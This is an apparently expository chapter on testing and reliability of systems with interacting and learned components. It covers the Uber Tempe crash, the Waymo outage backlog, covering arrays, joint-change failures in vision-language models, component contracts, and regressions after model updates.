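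These are shares of observed failures, not of underlying faults, and one fault can produce many failures. The models in the study are also old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information, though a supervisor cannot ask about a requirement it has no reason to suspect exists.

Agents have interfaces with their tools as well as with each other. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how well a single agent copes when a tool interface changes in form but not in meaning. A tester might rename a parameter, reorder the fields in a reply or write dates in another format. The score is the agent's success rate after the change divided by its success rate before, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 72 after the change scores 0.9.

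A conventional program would often fail outright if someone renamed a parameter it relied on, so agents may be more tolerant of this fault. Rabanser and colleagues found that across 15 models released over two years, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose considerably more. Their overall measure also includes consistency and the agent's ability to judge its own chances of success, so interfaces alone cannot explain the slow progress.

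### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
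|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The lidar (a laser scanner) detected her, and the system classified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed to "vehicle", then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The classification changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The classification changed to an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around it |
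| 1.2 | The classification returned to "bicycle", now moving into the car's path, and the system recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | The system began a gradual slowdown and sounded an alarm |

The sensors did their job, since both had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact. The classifier did not, because it never settled on an answer and never recognised a pedestrian. What made this so damaging was a rule elsewhere in the software. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. It then treated an unknown object as stationary, and expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane. Herzberg had been walking steadily across the road, but the system kept discarding the evidence of it. (The hypothetical braking chain loses its cyclist in much the same way.)

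Two further design decisions removed the remaining protection. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause sudden braking, so they made the system wait one second after detecting an emergency so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The delay worked as designed, but by the time it ended, even hard braking could not have prevented the collision. In that situation, the design called only for a gradual slowdown.

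The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, which Uber disabled whenever the automated system was driving. It did so partly because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's, and partly because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems. The engineers recognised a possible interaction fault and dealt with it by disabling one of the components. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

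The operator was supposed to cover these gaps, but was looking at a phone. The Safety Board gave this as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Because a component also performed badly, and the operator wasn't watching the road, Tempe was not purely an interaction accident like the Mars lander's. The interactions explain why the car barely braked despite five seconds of detection. Uber later changed its system to keep the tracking history when a classification changed, removed the one-second delay, and changed its radar's frequency so that Volvo's emergency brake could stay on.

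### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained the problem in a statement a few days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm its assessment of the situation. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage produced a spike in these requests. A backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

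On this account, the cars recognised the dark lights and asked for help as intended, and the remote staff answered as quickly as they could. The failure arose because all the cars relied on the same group of people. On an ordinary day, one car's request has almost no effect on another's. During the outage, every request lengthened the queue for the rest. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait half an hour. (These numbers are only an illustration, as Waymo's statement did not give the length of the delays or the number of cars that stopped.)

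To reveal the problem, a test would have needed many cars, many dark junctions and a realistic number of staff, all at once. Testing one car at one dark junction, or every pair of components inside the car, would have missed it. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. Its remedy was to tell the cars when there was a wider power cut, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks at a time when pedestrians and other drivers are behaving less predictably than usual.

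## Testing combinations and the number of factors behind a failure

The Waymo failure in San Francisco depended on only three conditions, and the routes and passengers hardly mattered. If most failures are like this, premise 3 matters much less. Tests can still cover only a tiny part of all possible combinations, but that may be enough if every small group of conditions occurs together in at least one test, which takes surprisingly few tests.

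### Counting the conditions

The *interaction order* of a failure is the number of factors that must take particular values together for the failure to appear. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives an example of order two, a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes.

The order is the number of conditions involved, which can differ from the number of components. In the braking chain, the failure that lost the cyclist involved at least three components but perhaps only two conditions, the lamp post and the parked van.

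Kuhn and colleagues examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Across all of it, most failures needed only one particular value, and none needed more than six. The earlier studies gave these results:

| Failures or faults | Share that simple tests would find | Highest order |
|---|---|---|
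| 109 recalls of medical devices | 97%, by testing all pairs of values | 4 |
| Early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache server | Over 70%, by testing all pairs | 6 |
| Planning software on a NASA space probe: failures to find a correct plan | Over 80%, by testing all pairs | Not studied |
| The same planning software: engine and interface bugs | About half, by testing all pairs | Not studied |
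| Operating-system calls in 15 commercial systems | Over 80%, by testing single values | Not studied |

Kuhn did this work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* uses the term *interaction rule* for the pattern that most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, summarise the data as showing that tests of all pairs find over 70% of faults and tests of all triples find about 90%. Kuhn, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, adds data from network-security software and from an aircraft collision-avoidance module in which researchers had planted faults. The curves look similar, and NIST reports that it has never seen a failure involving more than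 six factors.

The way programmers nest conditions may explain why few failures depend on many factors. One medical device failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. In Kuhn's illustration of how this can happen, the program checks the altitude, then checks the flow rate inside that branch, and the faulty lines run only if both conditions hold. A fault that needed six factors might lie inside six nested checks, and programmers probably don't write much code like that.

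The evidence is weaker than the curves make it appear. Only 109 of the 342 recalls in the medical study had records detailed enough to count the conditions. Failures that nobody could reproduce are probably over-represented among the rest, and those may well be the ones with many conditions. The sample could also have missed rare failures that need more factors than the observed maximum. If one failure in a hundred needed seven factors, a random sample of 109 would contain none of them about a third of the time. Some of the browser and server reports were unclear, and the researchers counted doubtful conditions as necessary, so a few of the failures recorded with many conditions may have needed fewer.

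Kuhn also tentatively suggests that the curve shifts as people find and remove faults. The medical devices had hundreds of users, while the browser had tens of millions, who would have run into the simple failures long ago. If he is right, the failures left in a mature product will involve more factors than the historical shares imply. But the 2004 data don't clearly support this. Kuhn and colleagues expected failures in released products to be harder to trigger than failures during development, but found the opposite for medical devices.

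The spacecraft planner is the most relevant example for interface faults. Testing all pairs of factor values would have missed about half of its engine and interface bugs, and nobody investigated how many factors had to combine to trigger the missed bugs.

### Building a covering array

A *covering array* is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. With t = 2 it is a pairwise array. Suppose that testers of the emergency brake want to vary four conditions, each of which is either present or absent. There are 16 full combinations. There are also six pairs of conditions with four combinations each, making 24 pairs of values. Five tests cover all 24:

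| Test | Dark | Rain | Full load | Downhill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | No | No | Yes |

Five tests cover every combination of any two of the four conditions. The first test has all four conditions present, and each of the others has only one. For darkness and rain, for example, test 1 has both, test 2 has only darkness, test 3 has only rain, and tests 4 and 5 have neither. The same reasoning works for any other pair. NIST notes that five is the minimum. Four tests would have to show each combination exactly once for every pair of conditions, which is possible for at most three conditions.

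Any failure of order two will appear in at least one of these tests, although the testers may need a few more to identify which pair caused it. The tests can miss a failure of order three. For example, they will not reveal a brake failure that occurs only in the dark, in the rain and without a full load, because the only test with both darkness and rain also has a full load. An array for triples would include that case.

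### Why the arrays stay small

Any t factors with v values each have v^t combinations, and each test covers only one of them, so a covering array needs at least v^t tests. It usually needs more because the same tests must also cover the combinations of every other group of t factors.

Random choice gives an estimate of how many more. Suppose that a tester picks every value at random. A particular combination of t values appears in a given test with probability 1/v^t, so N tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/v^t)^N, which is at most e^(−N/v^t). With n factors there are C(n,t) × v^t combinations to cover, as in the earlier counting formula. The expected number that all N tests miss is therefore at most

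C(n,t) × v^t × e^(−N/v^t).

If the average number of missed combinations is less than one, some set of N tests misses none, because a whole number cannot average less than one unless it is sometimes zero. Solving for N gives about v^t × ln(C(n,t) × v^t) tests. Since C(n,t) is at most n^t, this is no more than t × v^t × (ln n + ln v). For fixed t and v, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of n. Each extra test covers about the same fraction of the combinations still missing, so a modest number of extra tests can cover a large increase in combinations.

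Suppose the brake's testers list 20 factors with four values each, such as weather, road surface and the pedestrian's clothing. This gives 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, full combinations, but only 190 × 16 = 3,040 pairs of values and 1,140 × 64 = 72,960 triples. Each test covers 190 of the pairs and 1,140 of the triples. By the random argument, 129 tests are enough to cover all the pairs and 717 are enough to cover all the triples.

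Published arrays do better than random choice. Bryce, Lei and colleagues report that 45 tests can cover all pairs for 20 factors with five values each. The same number is enough for four values, because testers can replace the fifth value with any of the others. Four values need at least 21 tests, since *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Östergård and Stevens, 2019) gives 21 as the exact minimum for only seven such factors. At one test a minute, 45 tests take 45 minutes, while all 1.1 trillion combinations of 20 four-value factors would take about two million years.

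Other published sizes show the effect of changing the number of factors, the number of values and the order:

| Factors and values | All combinations | What the array covers | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 factors, 2 values | 1,024 | All pairs | 6 |
| 10 factors, 2 values | 1,024 | All triples | 13 |
| 20 factors, 10 values | 10^20 | All pairs | 180 |
| 10 factors, 6 values | About 60 million | All groups of four | 3,713 |
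| 20 factors, 6 values | About 3.7 × 10^15 | All groups of four | 6,015 |

The six-test array comes from Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, and Colbourn prints the array of 13. Kuhn and colleagues report the figure of 180. The last two rows are from NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, where the number of tests grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of factors. Going from 10 factors to 20 adds 2,302 tests, and going from 20 to 38 adds another 2,342.

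The v^t term makes the number of tests grow quickly as factors take more values or as testers cover larger groups of factors. For 20 factors with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering all groups of four may take 20,000 tests, compared with 180 for pairs. A team could run that many in a simulator, but not on a test track with a dummy pedestrian. NIST therefore advises testers to keep each factor below about ten values and not to worry about having hundreds of factors, since it has produced arrays for more than 2,000.

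*Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) explains that mathematicians know the exact minimum size of a covering array systematically only in special cases, such as pairs of two-valued factors. Real systems also have impossible combinations, such as snow on a hot day, which the tests have to avoid. Serra and colleagues note that even the two-valued problem then becomes NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case efficiently. In practice this matters little, because an array slightly longer than the minimum still covers every required combination.

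### What a covering array takes for granted

NIST describes tests of all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", though it adds "within reason". Several studies found that such tests detected every fault that exhaustive testing did. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets on open-source programs and concluded that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults. But NIST acknowledges that even an array that covers everything on its list is not guaranteed to find all defects.

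The factors have to be discrete, so testers must divide a continuous quantity such as distance into ranges within which the system behaves the same way. If a fault affects only pedestrians between 31 and 32 metres away, and the tester represents "20 to 40 metres" by a single test at 30, the array misses the fault even though it covers the range.

Choosing the factors is harder. The Mars Polar Lander's shutdown required only one unusual condition, a false signal from a leg sensor. The altitude threshold and the software that set the flag were part of every normal landing, so the failure's order is one, even though it looks like a complicated interaction. Any array that included a brief signal among the sensor's values, and not just a permanent one, would have found the fault. Kuhn and colleagues make a similar point about the first Ariane 5 rocket. Its software failed on a numerical conversion,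 and the only operating condition needed for this was a higher horizontal velocity than the previous rocket's.

As a partial check, NIST suggests measuring the share of the program's branches that the tests exercise. A low share is a sign of poorly chosen factors or values. The check cannot reveal a missing factor that has no branch of its own, such as the number of other cars waiting for the same remote staff.

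Each test also needs an oracle. Judging the results of 6,015 tests at two minutes each would take a person about 200 hours.

Kuhn and colleagues warn that covering arrays may work less well for real-time software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. They give the example of the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events left critical processes stuck waiting for one another. The late "Fire Enable" command in Leveson's missile-defence example is a similar case. Testers can list "which command arrives first" as a factor, but only if they have already thought of the problem, and the number of possible orders soon becomes unmanageable as sequences get longer.

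### Learned models and joint changes

The explanation from nested checks does not apply to a neural network. Nobody wrote a branch for "dark and raining" inside the camera detector. Its output comes from a long calculation that can use every part of the image, so there is no obvious reason for its failures to depend on only two or three conditions, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

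*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models that answer a written question about a picture. It started with 1,500 questions and applied five kinds of picture change, such as blur and extra noise, and five kinds of text change, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Every question therefore had 20 versions with only the picture altered, 20 with only the text altered, and 20 × 20 = 400 with both. Running every version on all four models required about 2.6 million answers.

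Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family answered 540 and 658 questions correctly both in the original form and in all 40 versions with a single change. Qwen2.5-VL failed on 29% of its questions under at least one of the 400 joint changes, and Qwen3-VL failed on 26%. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred and when the question had a few misread letters, but answered "brown" when both changes were made together.

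Some of these failures could come from random variation between runs or from errors in the automatic grading. When Wan and Wang reran the recorded Qwen failures, about 90% recurred, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passing cases turned into failures. They also checked 71 of the failures by hand and accepted 57 as genuine joint failures. The count therefore includes some mistakes, but too few to explain the result. The models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger ones might do better.

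Wan and Wang also asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 joint tests per question:

| How the tester chooses the 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Changes that most often caused failures in other models | 80% | 80% |

The pairwise arrays did only moderately better than chance. They described each test by four factors: the kind of picture change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength. An array of 25 tests combines blur with misread letters once, at one of the 16 possible pairs of strengths. The "black" and "brown" question failed at four of those 16 pairs and nowhere else in the library, so such an array would have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding the failure. With these factors, the failure has order four. A tester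 could instead use two factors, the altered picture and the altered wording. The failure would then have order two, but covering all pairs would require all 400 tests. The interaction rule is useful only if the same choice of factors gives failures a low order and allows a short array.

Trying the strongest changes first can miss failures. Even after a question passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, there was an 11% to 14% chance that it failed at some weaker strength. The researchers generated each strength separately, so a version with many typing errors can leave intact the one word that a version with fewer errors damages.

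Past results from other models were the best guide, but collecting them from scratch takes more than 300,000 model calls. Using them therefore makes most sense for a developer that already has results from earlier versions.

### Predictable averages, hidden failures

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It predicts how a model will perform under three or four simultaneous changes from tests with only one or two at a time. Performance is measured as the share of test inputs on which the model is still correct. If the model is correct on 90% of inputs with blur, 80% with dim light and 70% with low contrast, and the three act independently, the prediction for all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

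Changes often do not act independently, so TestifAI learns their combined effects from test results. With three kinds of change, each absent or at one of five strengths, there are 216 settings. One has no change, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. TestifAI runs the 91 settings with at most two changes and records which answers are correct. It then trains a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, to predict the results for the other 125.

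Arif and colleagues tried this on five tasks, including reading traffic signs and detecting objects in driving scenes, and measured the true results for every setting. They report an error of less than 7% in the overall averages, with 60% to 80% fewer model runs. For individual settings, more than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points, although this includes the 91 settings used to train the forest. The error was larger where all three changes were strong, reaching about 11 points in the worst case. They warn that the method may fail if three changes together have an effect that no pair reveals, and recommend adding a few tests of three changes where someone suspects such an effect.

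So something like the interaction rule does hold for these models, but for averages. Pairs of changes contain most of the information needed to predict the overall effect of three or four. This is compatible with M3-Test because an average does not identify the inputs that fail. Wan and Wang give an example with four requests, here with a blurred picture and a mistyped question:

| Request | Blur alone | Typing errors alone | Both, first model | Both, second model |
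|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| B | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| C | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Both models answer half the requests correctly under every kind of change, so a prediction of 50% would be exactly right for either. But request A is the one request that passed both single tests, and only the first model still answers it correctly under the joint change.

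On the questions that passed every single-change test, the two Qwen models failed 0.5% and 0.4% of the joint tests. The failures were spread over more than a quarter of these questions, with about seven per affected question. A method whose average can be wrong by several percentage points cannot reliably tell a failure rate of 0.5% from zero, let alone identify which questions are affected.

The higher figure, 26% to 29%, can also mislead. It is not the chance of a wrong answer in use, because a user sends one picture and one question, not 400 versions of them. It would also rise if the researchers added more kinds of change, because each question would have more chances to fail. For a question that passed all the single tests, a joint change picked at random from the library caused a wrong answer about once in 200 to 240 tries. That rate may be acceptable in an app that describes holiday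 photos. But if a pedestrian detector missed people at the same rate whenever two harmless-looking conditions coincided, the radar and the rest of the braking system would have to compensate.

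## Learned components without specifications

Engineers normally use specifications to work out whether the rest of a braking system can compensate for an undetected pedestrian. If every part has a specification, teams can test the parts separately and still draw conclusions about the whole car. According to the first half of premise 4, this stops working when a part is learned, because developers usually train a component when nobody can write down the rule it should follow.

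### Assumptions and guarantees

A specification that supports this kind of reasoning has two halves: an assumption about what the part receives, and a guarantee about what it then does. Engineers call the pair a *contract*. Suppose two parts of the braking chain have these contracts:

- Planner: if every distance it receives is within 2 metres of the truth, it requests hard braking while a pedestrian ahead is still at least 18 metres away.
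- Brake controller: if the road is dry and the car is travelling at no more than 50 kilometres an hour, the car stops within 15 metres of a request.

Under both assumptions, the car stops at least 3 metres short of a stationary pedestrian. One team can test the planner with invented distances while another tests the brakes on a track, and neither has to read the other's code. Either team can also replace its part if the new part meets the contract.

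Researchers write ⟨A, M, P⟩ to mean that component M has property P whenever assumption A holds. Suppose M₁ is the planner and brakes, and M₂ is everything that supplies their distances. The whole system has property P if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ is true and M₂ always makes A true. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides a system this way, separating the controller and the vehicle's motion from the camera and neural network. Finding suitable assumptions and guarantees is the hard part, according to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018). The Mars Polar Lander's touchdown code worked only if two "on" readings meant that a leg was on the ground, which the sensors had never guaranteed.

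Without contracts, engineers have to rely on Leveson's four conditions for analyzing parts separately. She gives weight as an example of a property that can be analyzed this way, since engineers can weigh the pieces of an object and add up the results.

| Condition | The weight of a car | A braking system |
|---|---|---|
| Parts operate independently | Removing the seats does not make the engine lighter | Programs on one processor can delay each other |
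| Parts behave the same alone and in place | A wheel weighs the same on the scales and on the car | A planner tested on clean data receives noisy data on the road |
| There is no feedback or other indirect interaction | No piece's weight affects another's | Braking tips the camera down |
| Engineers can examine interactions in pairs and combine the results | There are none to examine | The lost cyclist involved at least three parts |

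A contract can replace the second condition. A part that meets its guarantee for every input its assumption allows will do so in the car as well as on the test bench. But a contract does not protect against influences that the assumption leaves out, such as a delay caused by a neighbouring program.

### A tax program and a caption writer

Kästner and colleagues compare a program that computes taxes with a system that writes captions for photographs. The tax program has three parts, which work out the taxable income, calculate the deductions and produce the return. Each part's output is either right or wrong for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault is in the income part. Correcting it may expose another existing bug, but the specification shows which part contains that bug.

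The caption system also has three parts, all of them learned. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, describe how it works:

1. A detector looks at the picture and lists words for what it contains, each with a score. It can choose from the 1,000 commonest words in the training captions.
2. A language model, which never receives the picture, turns the words into the 500 most likely sentences.
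3. A reranker compares the sentences with the picture and picks one.

The system captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although it contained no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model had used the word in an odd sentence, which it ranked 108th out of 500. The reranker then chose that sentence over higher-ranked ones. Any of the three components could have prevented the caption by performing slightly better, and no specification defines which of them should have.

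A second picture showed a teddy bear, a keyboard and a pair of glasses. The detector wrongly added a computer, and the system produced the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". When the researchers removed "computer" and gave full scores to the objects actually in the picture, the caption got worse, describing a person in glasses holding the bear. The language model apparently assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and added a person to wear them. Nushi and colleagues call this a *non-monotonic error*, in which improving one component makes the whole system's output worse.

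They also measured how much each repair would improve the whole system. Building better models would have been slow, so they paid people online to correct one model's output for 1,000 pictures. They then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had people rate the new captions.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
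| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Correcting the detector increased the number of satisfactory captions by 18%, correcting the language model by 3%, and correcting the reranker by 27%. Correcting all three increased it by 50%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most.

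Correcting the detector's activities by hand made the captions slightly worse, whether or not people also corrected the objects. One reason was that the language model often could not make a sensible sentence from the corrected list, and produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office". The drops may be due to chance, since they amount to 7 and 11 pictures in 1,000 and the ratings are opinions. Either way, correcting the activities did not improve the captions.

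Some rival systems in the same captioning competition used a single model, which avoids these interfaces. AI agents have them again, because developers assemble agents from optional parts such as planning steps and tools. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested a question-answering agent built on a small language model. Over ten runs of 100 questions, it scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with every part switched on. Changes that lower a score separately can also raise it together. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a coding agent had a reliability score of 69.9. One change lowered it to 69.1 and another lowered it to 68.0. If these effects simply added, both changes together would give 67.2, but the actual score was 72.6. Some of these gaps may be chance, but a developer who tested each change alone would have rejected both.

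### What happens when one model changes

Learned parts affect each other in this way because each adapts to the others' outputs, including their errors. Suppose a braking system's planner is also learned, and is trained with a detector that reports every distance 10% too short. The planner learns to brake when the detector reports 18 metres, which is really 20. If someone then corrects the detector, the planner still brakes at a reported 18 metres, which is now the true distance. The car brakes 2 metres later than before, even though the only change was to make the detector more accurate.

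*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, is the classic account of this problem. They call it *entanglement*, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a model changes, retraining can alter the importance of all the others. They also warn about teams that use a model's output without telling its owners, who then cannot know what an update will break. Two models can affect each other with no data passing between them. If one chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving the first changes what people click on, and those clicks train the second. Leveson's third condition rules out this kind of indirect feedback.

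When one model changes, retraining every model that depends on it is not always enough to prevent a drop in performance. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that estimates depth from a pair of cameras and passes the estimate to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. A new version of the depth model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21 on their chosen measure. The car detector's precision score fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even after they retrained it on the new model's output.

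The new depth model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most cars were. The researchers tested pedestrian detection only within 20 metres, yet the score of one of the two detectors fell from 34.42 to 27.64. They suggest that noisier images of distant pedestrians had harmed its training. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, it did better with the new depth model than with the old one.

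This is one system, and the researchers produced the "improvement" by changing what the depth model was trained to minimise. Large upstream improvements can still help a great deal, since perfect depth data raised the car detector's score to 68.06. But "better" here means a lower average error, and the average can fall while the cases that matter most to the next component get worse. A tax program, by contrast, has a definition of "correct" that holds for every user of its output.

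Updates to commercial language models create the same problem for companies that build on them. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe their company's search product, which makes 33 model calls for an average query. Its prompts (the written instructions sent to the model) passed every test with GPT-4-32k, but the same prompts passed 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. Among other mistakes, the newer models invented database columns, and GPT-4.5-preview added remarks that the next program could not read.

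OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally, which many customers would consider an improvement. The old prompts depended on the model inferring unstated instructions. Rewriting them brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%, but the company could repair the damage only because its large set of tests had revealed it.

Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of an upstream model until someone has checked the new one. That works when the company using the model also controls it, but an outside vendor can withdraw the old version. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k and three months' notice for GPT-4.5-preview.

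Overall scores can hide *negative flips*, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In one example from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), a version of Alibaba's Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and its successor chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that would identify such cases in advance, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions. Several signs helped on some tasks, but none was best across all the tasks and updates. The models were small, and larger ones may be more predictable.

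*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) counted negative flips, or successes lost after a change, in the search step that finds documents for a language model to read. On one set of 3,452 questions, keyword search put a relevant passage in its top ten for 1,600. A learned replacement did so for 2,959, but failed on 63 of the 1,600. When only the first result counted, learned replacements lost between 8.6% and 37.5% of the earlier successes, depending on the model and the questions. Keyword search is ordinary software, but small adjustments to two of its settings also lost 20 and 23 of the 1,600.

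### Judging an output without a specification

Testing for such losses requires an oracle. Without a specification there is no complete oracle, so testers use partial substitutes. The table shows four of them applied to the camera detector.

| Substitute | Example | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled samples | Compare the detector's output with people's labels on 10,000 images | A failure in conditions that the sample does not include |
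| Metamorphic relation | Mirror an image and check that each pedestrian moves to the mirrored position | A pedestrian missed in both images |
| Reference model | Compare the output with that of a larger, slower detector | A mistake that both detectors make |
| Invariant | Check that no pedestrian is 6 metres tall or moves 20 metres between images | Any wrong output that looks plausible |

Labelled samples are the most direct substitute for a specification, because people have decided what the right answer is. But people disagree about difficult cases, and for some components there is no right answer. The developers of the Rasa chatbot software report performance figures for only three of the six modules that Cao and colleagues examined, because the evaluation data have no correct answers for the other three. An intermediate result, such as the list of numbers that represents a word, can be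 judged only by how well it serves the components that use it.

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how a given change to the input should affect the output. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed testing with such relations in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains the idea with a program that squares numbers. Since 3 and −3 have the same square, the program should return the same result for both, and a tester can check this without knowing that the result is 9. A computer can generate millions of such pairs without labels. This test is weak, however, because a program that returns 0 for every number also passes.

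Metamorphic tests can also raise false alarms, because a change that should make no difference sometimes does. For example, swapping a word for a near-synonym can alter the meaning of a sentence. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) checked 937 apparent violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. Even so, language models have made the method more attractive. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 93 studies, reports that the models' open-ended and variable output makes the oracle problem worse.

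Reference models suit open-ended output because a language model can grade another model's answers. But the grader is also a learned component and can change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared successive models' grades with human grades for how well a document answered a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. With one fixed prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade 55.8% of the time and its successor, GPT-5 Mini, 35.6%. With a different prompt, which broke the task into a list of questions, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%.

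Some updates had little effect. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned only 2.3% of the grades from right to wrong under the first prompt. A team that uses a model as its oracle still has to recheck it against human grades after each update, because otherwise the team cannot tell whether a lower score means that the product got worse or that the grader changed.

Invariants take little effort to check, in operation as well as in testing, and they apply even to learned components with no exact specification. Kästner and colleagues suggest, for example, that a caption should always be short, whatever the picture. But a camera detector that never reports anything breaks no limit on height or movement, and it passes the mirror test on every image. Labelled samples would reveal this fault immediately, so the substitutes work best together. Even then, a plausible mistake in unlabelled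 conditions can pass all four if the reference model makes the same mistake.

### Weak specifications and narrow requirements

Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that conventional software also rarely has the strong formal specifications found in textbooks, and that most specifications are informal, incomplete or missing. Even formal documents can be inaccurate. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience of testing products for international security certificates. In a typical case, the written claims list twelve sets of encryption methods, but the tester finds that the device offers nine. The certificate covers only one version of the product in one configuration.

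Learned components differ from ordinary ones in degree, but the difference matters. When two teams disagree about how to calculate a deduction, they can look up the law or agree on a rule, and any result that breaks the rule is then a bug. Developers have no such rule for recognising a pedestrian in an image, and they accept in advance that a detector will sometimes be wrong.

Engineers can test a learned component without a complete specification. They can derive narrow requirements from what the rest of the system needs, and can prove mathematically that the component meets some of them. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 properties that developers can test, apart from the component's basic function. For a detector that processes camera images, requirements might include processing each image within 50 milliseconds and staying within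 a fixed amount of memory. Engineers can check both as readily as they check requirements for conventional software. In practice, developers often test only accuracy. When Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners what they test or should test, accuracy and similar measures made up about 19% of the answers, and the next most common properties about 6% each.

Narrow requirements also make updates easier. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that engineers may not need to verify a whole system again if a new component meets the same contract as the old one. It adds that the data passing through the interface must also keep the same meaning. Suppose the planner ignores objects with a confidence score below 0.8. If a new detector gives real pedestrians a score of 0.7 where the old one gave 0.9, the planner will no longer brake for them, even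 though the data format is unchanged. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) would allow upgrades that fit the interface but behave differently to run only in trials, either in a sandbox or alongside the working system.

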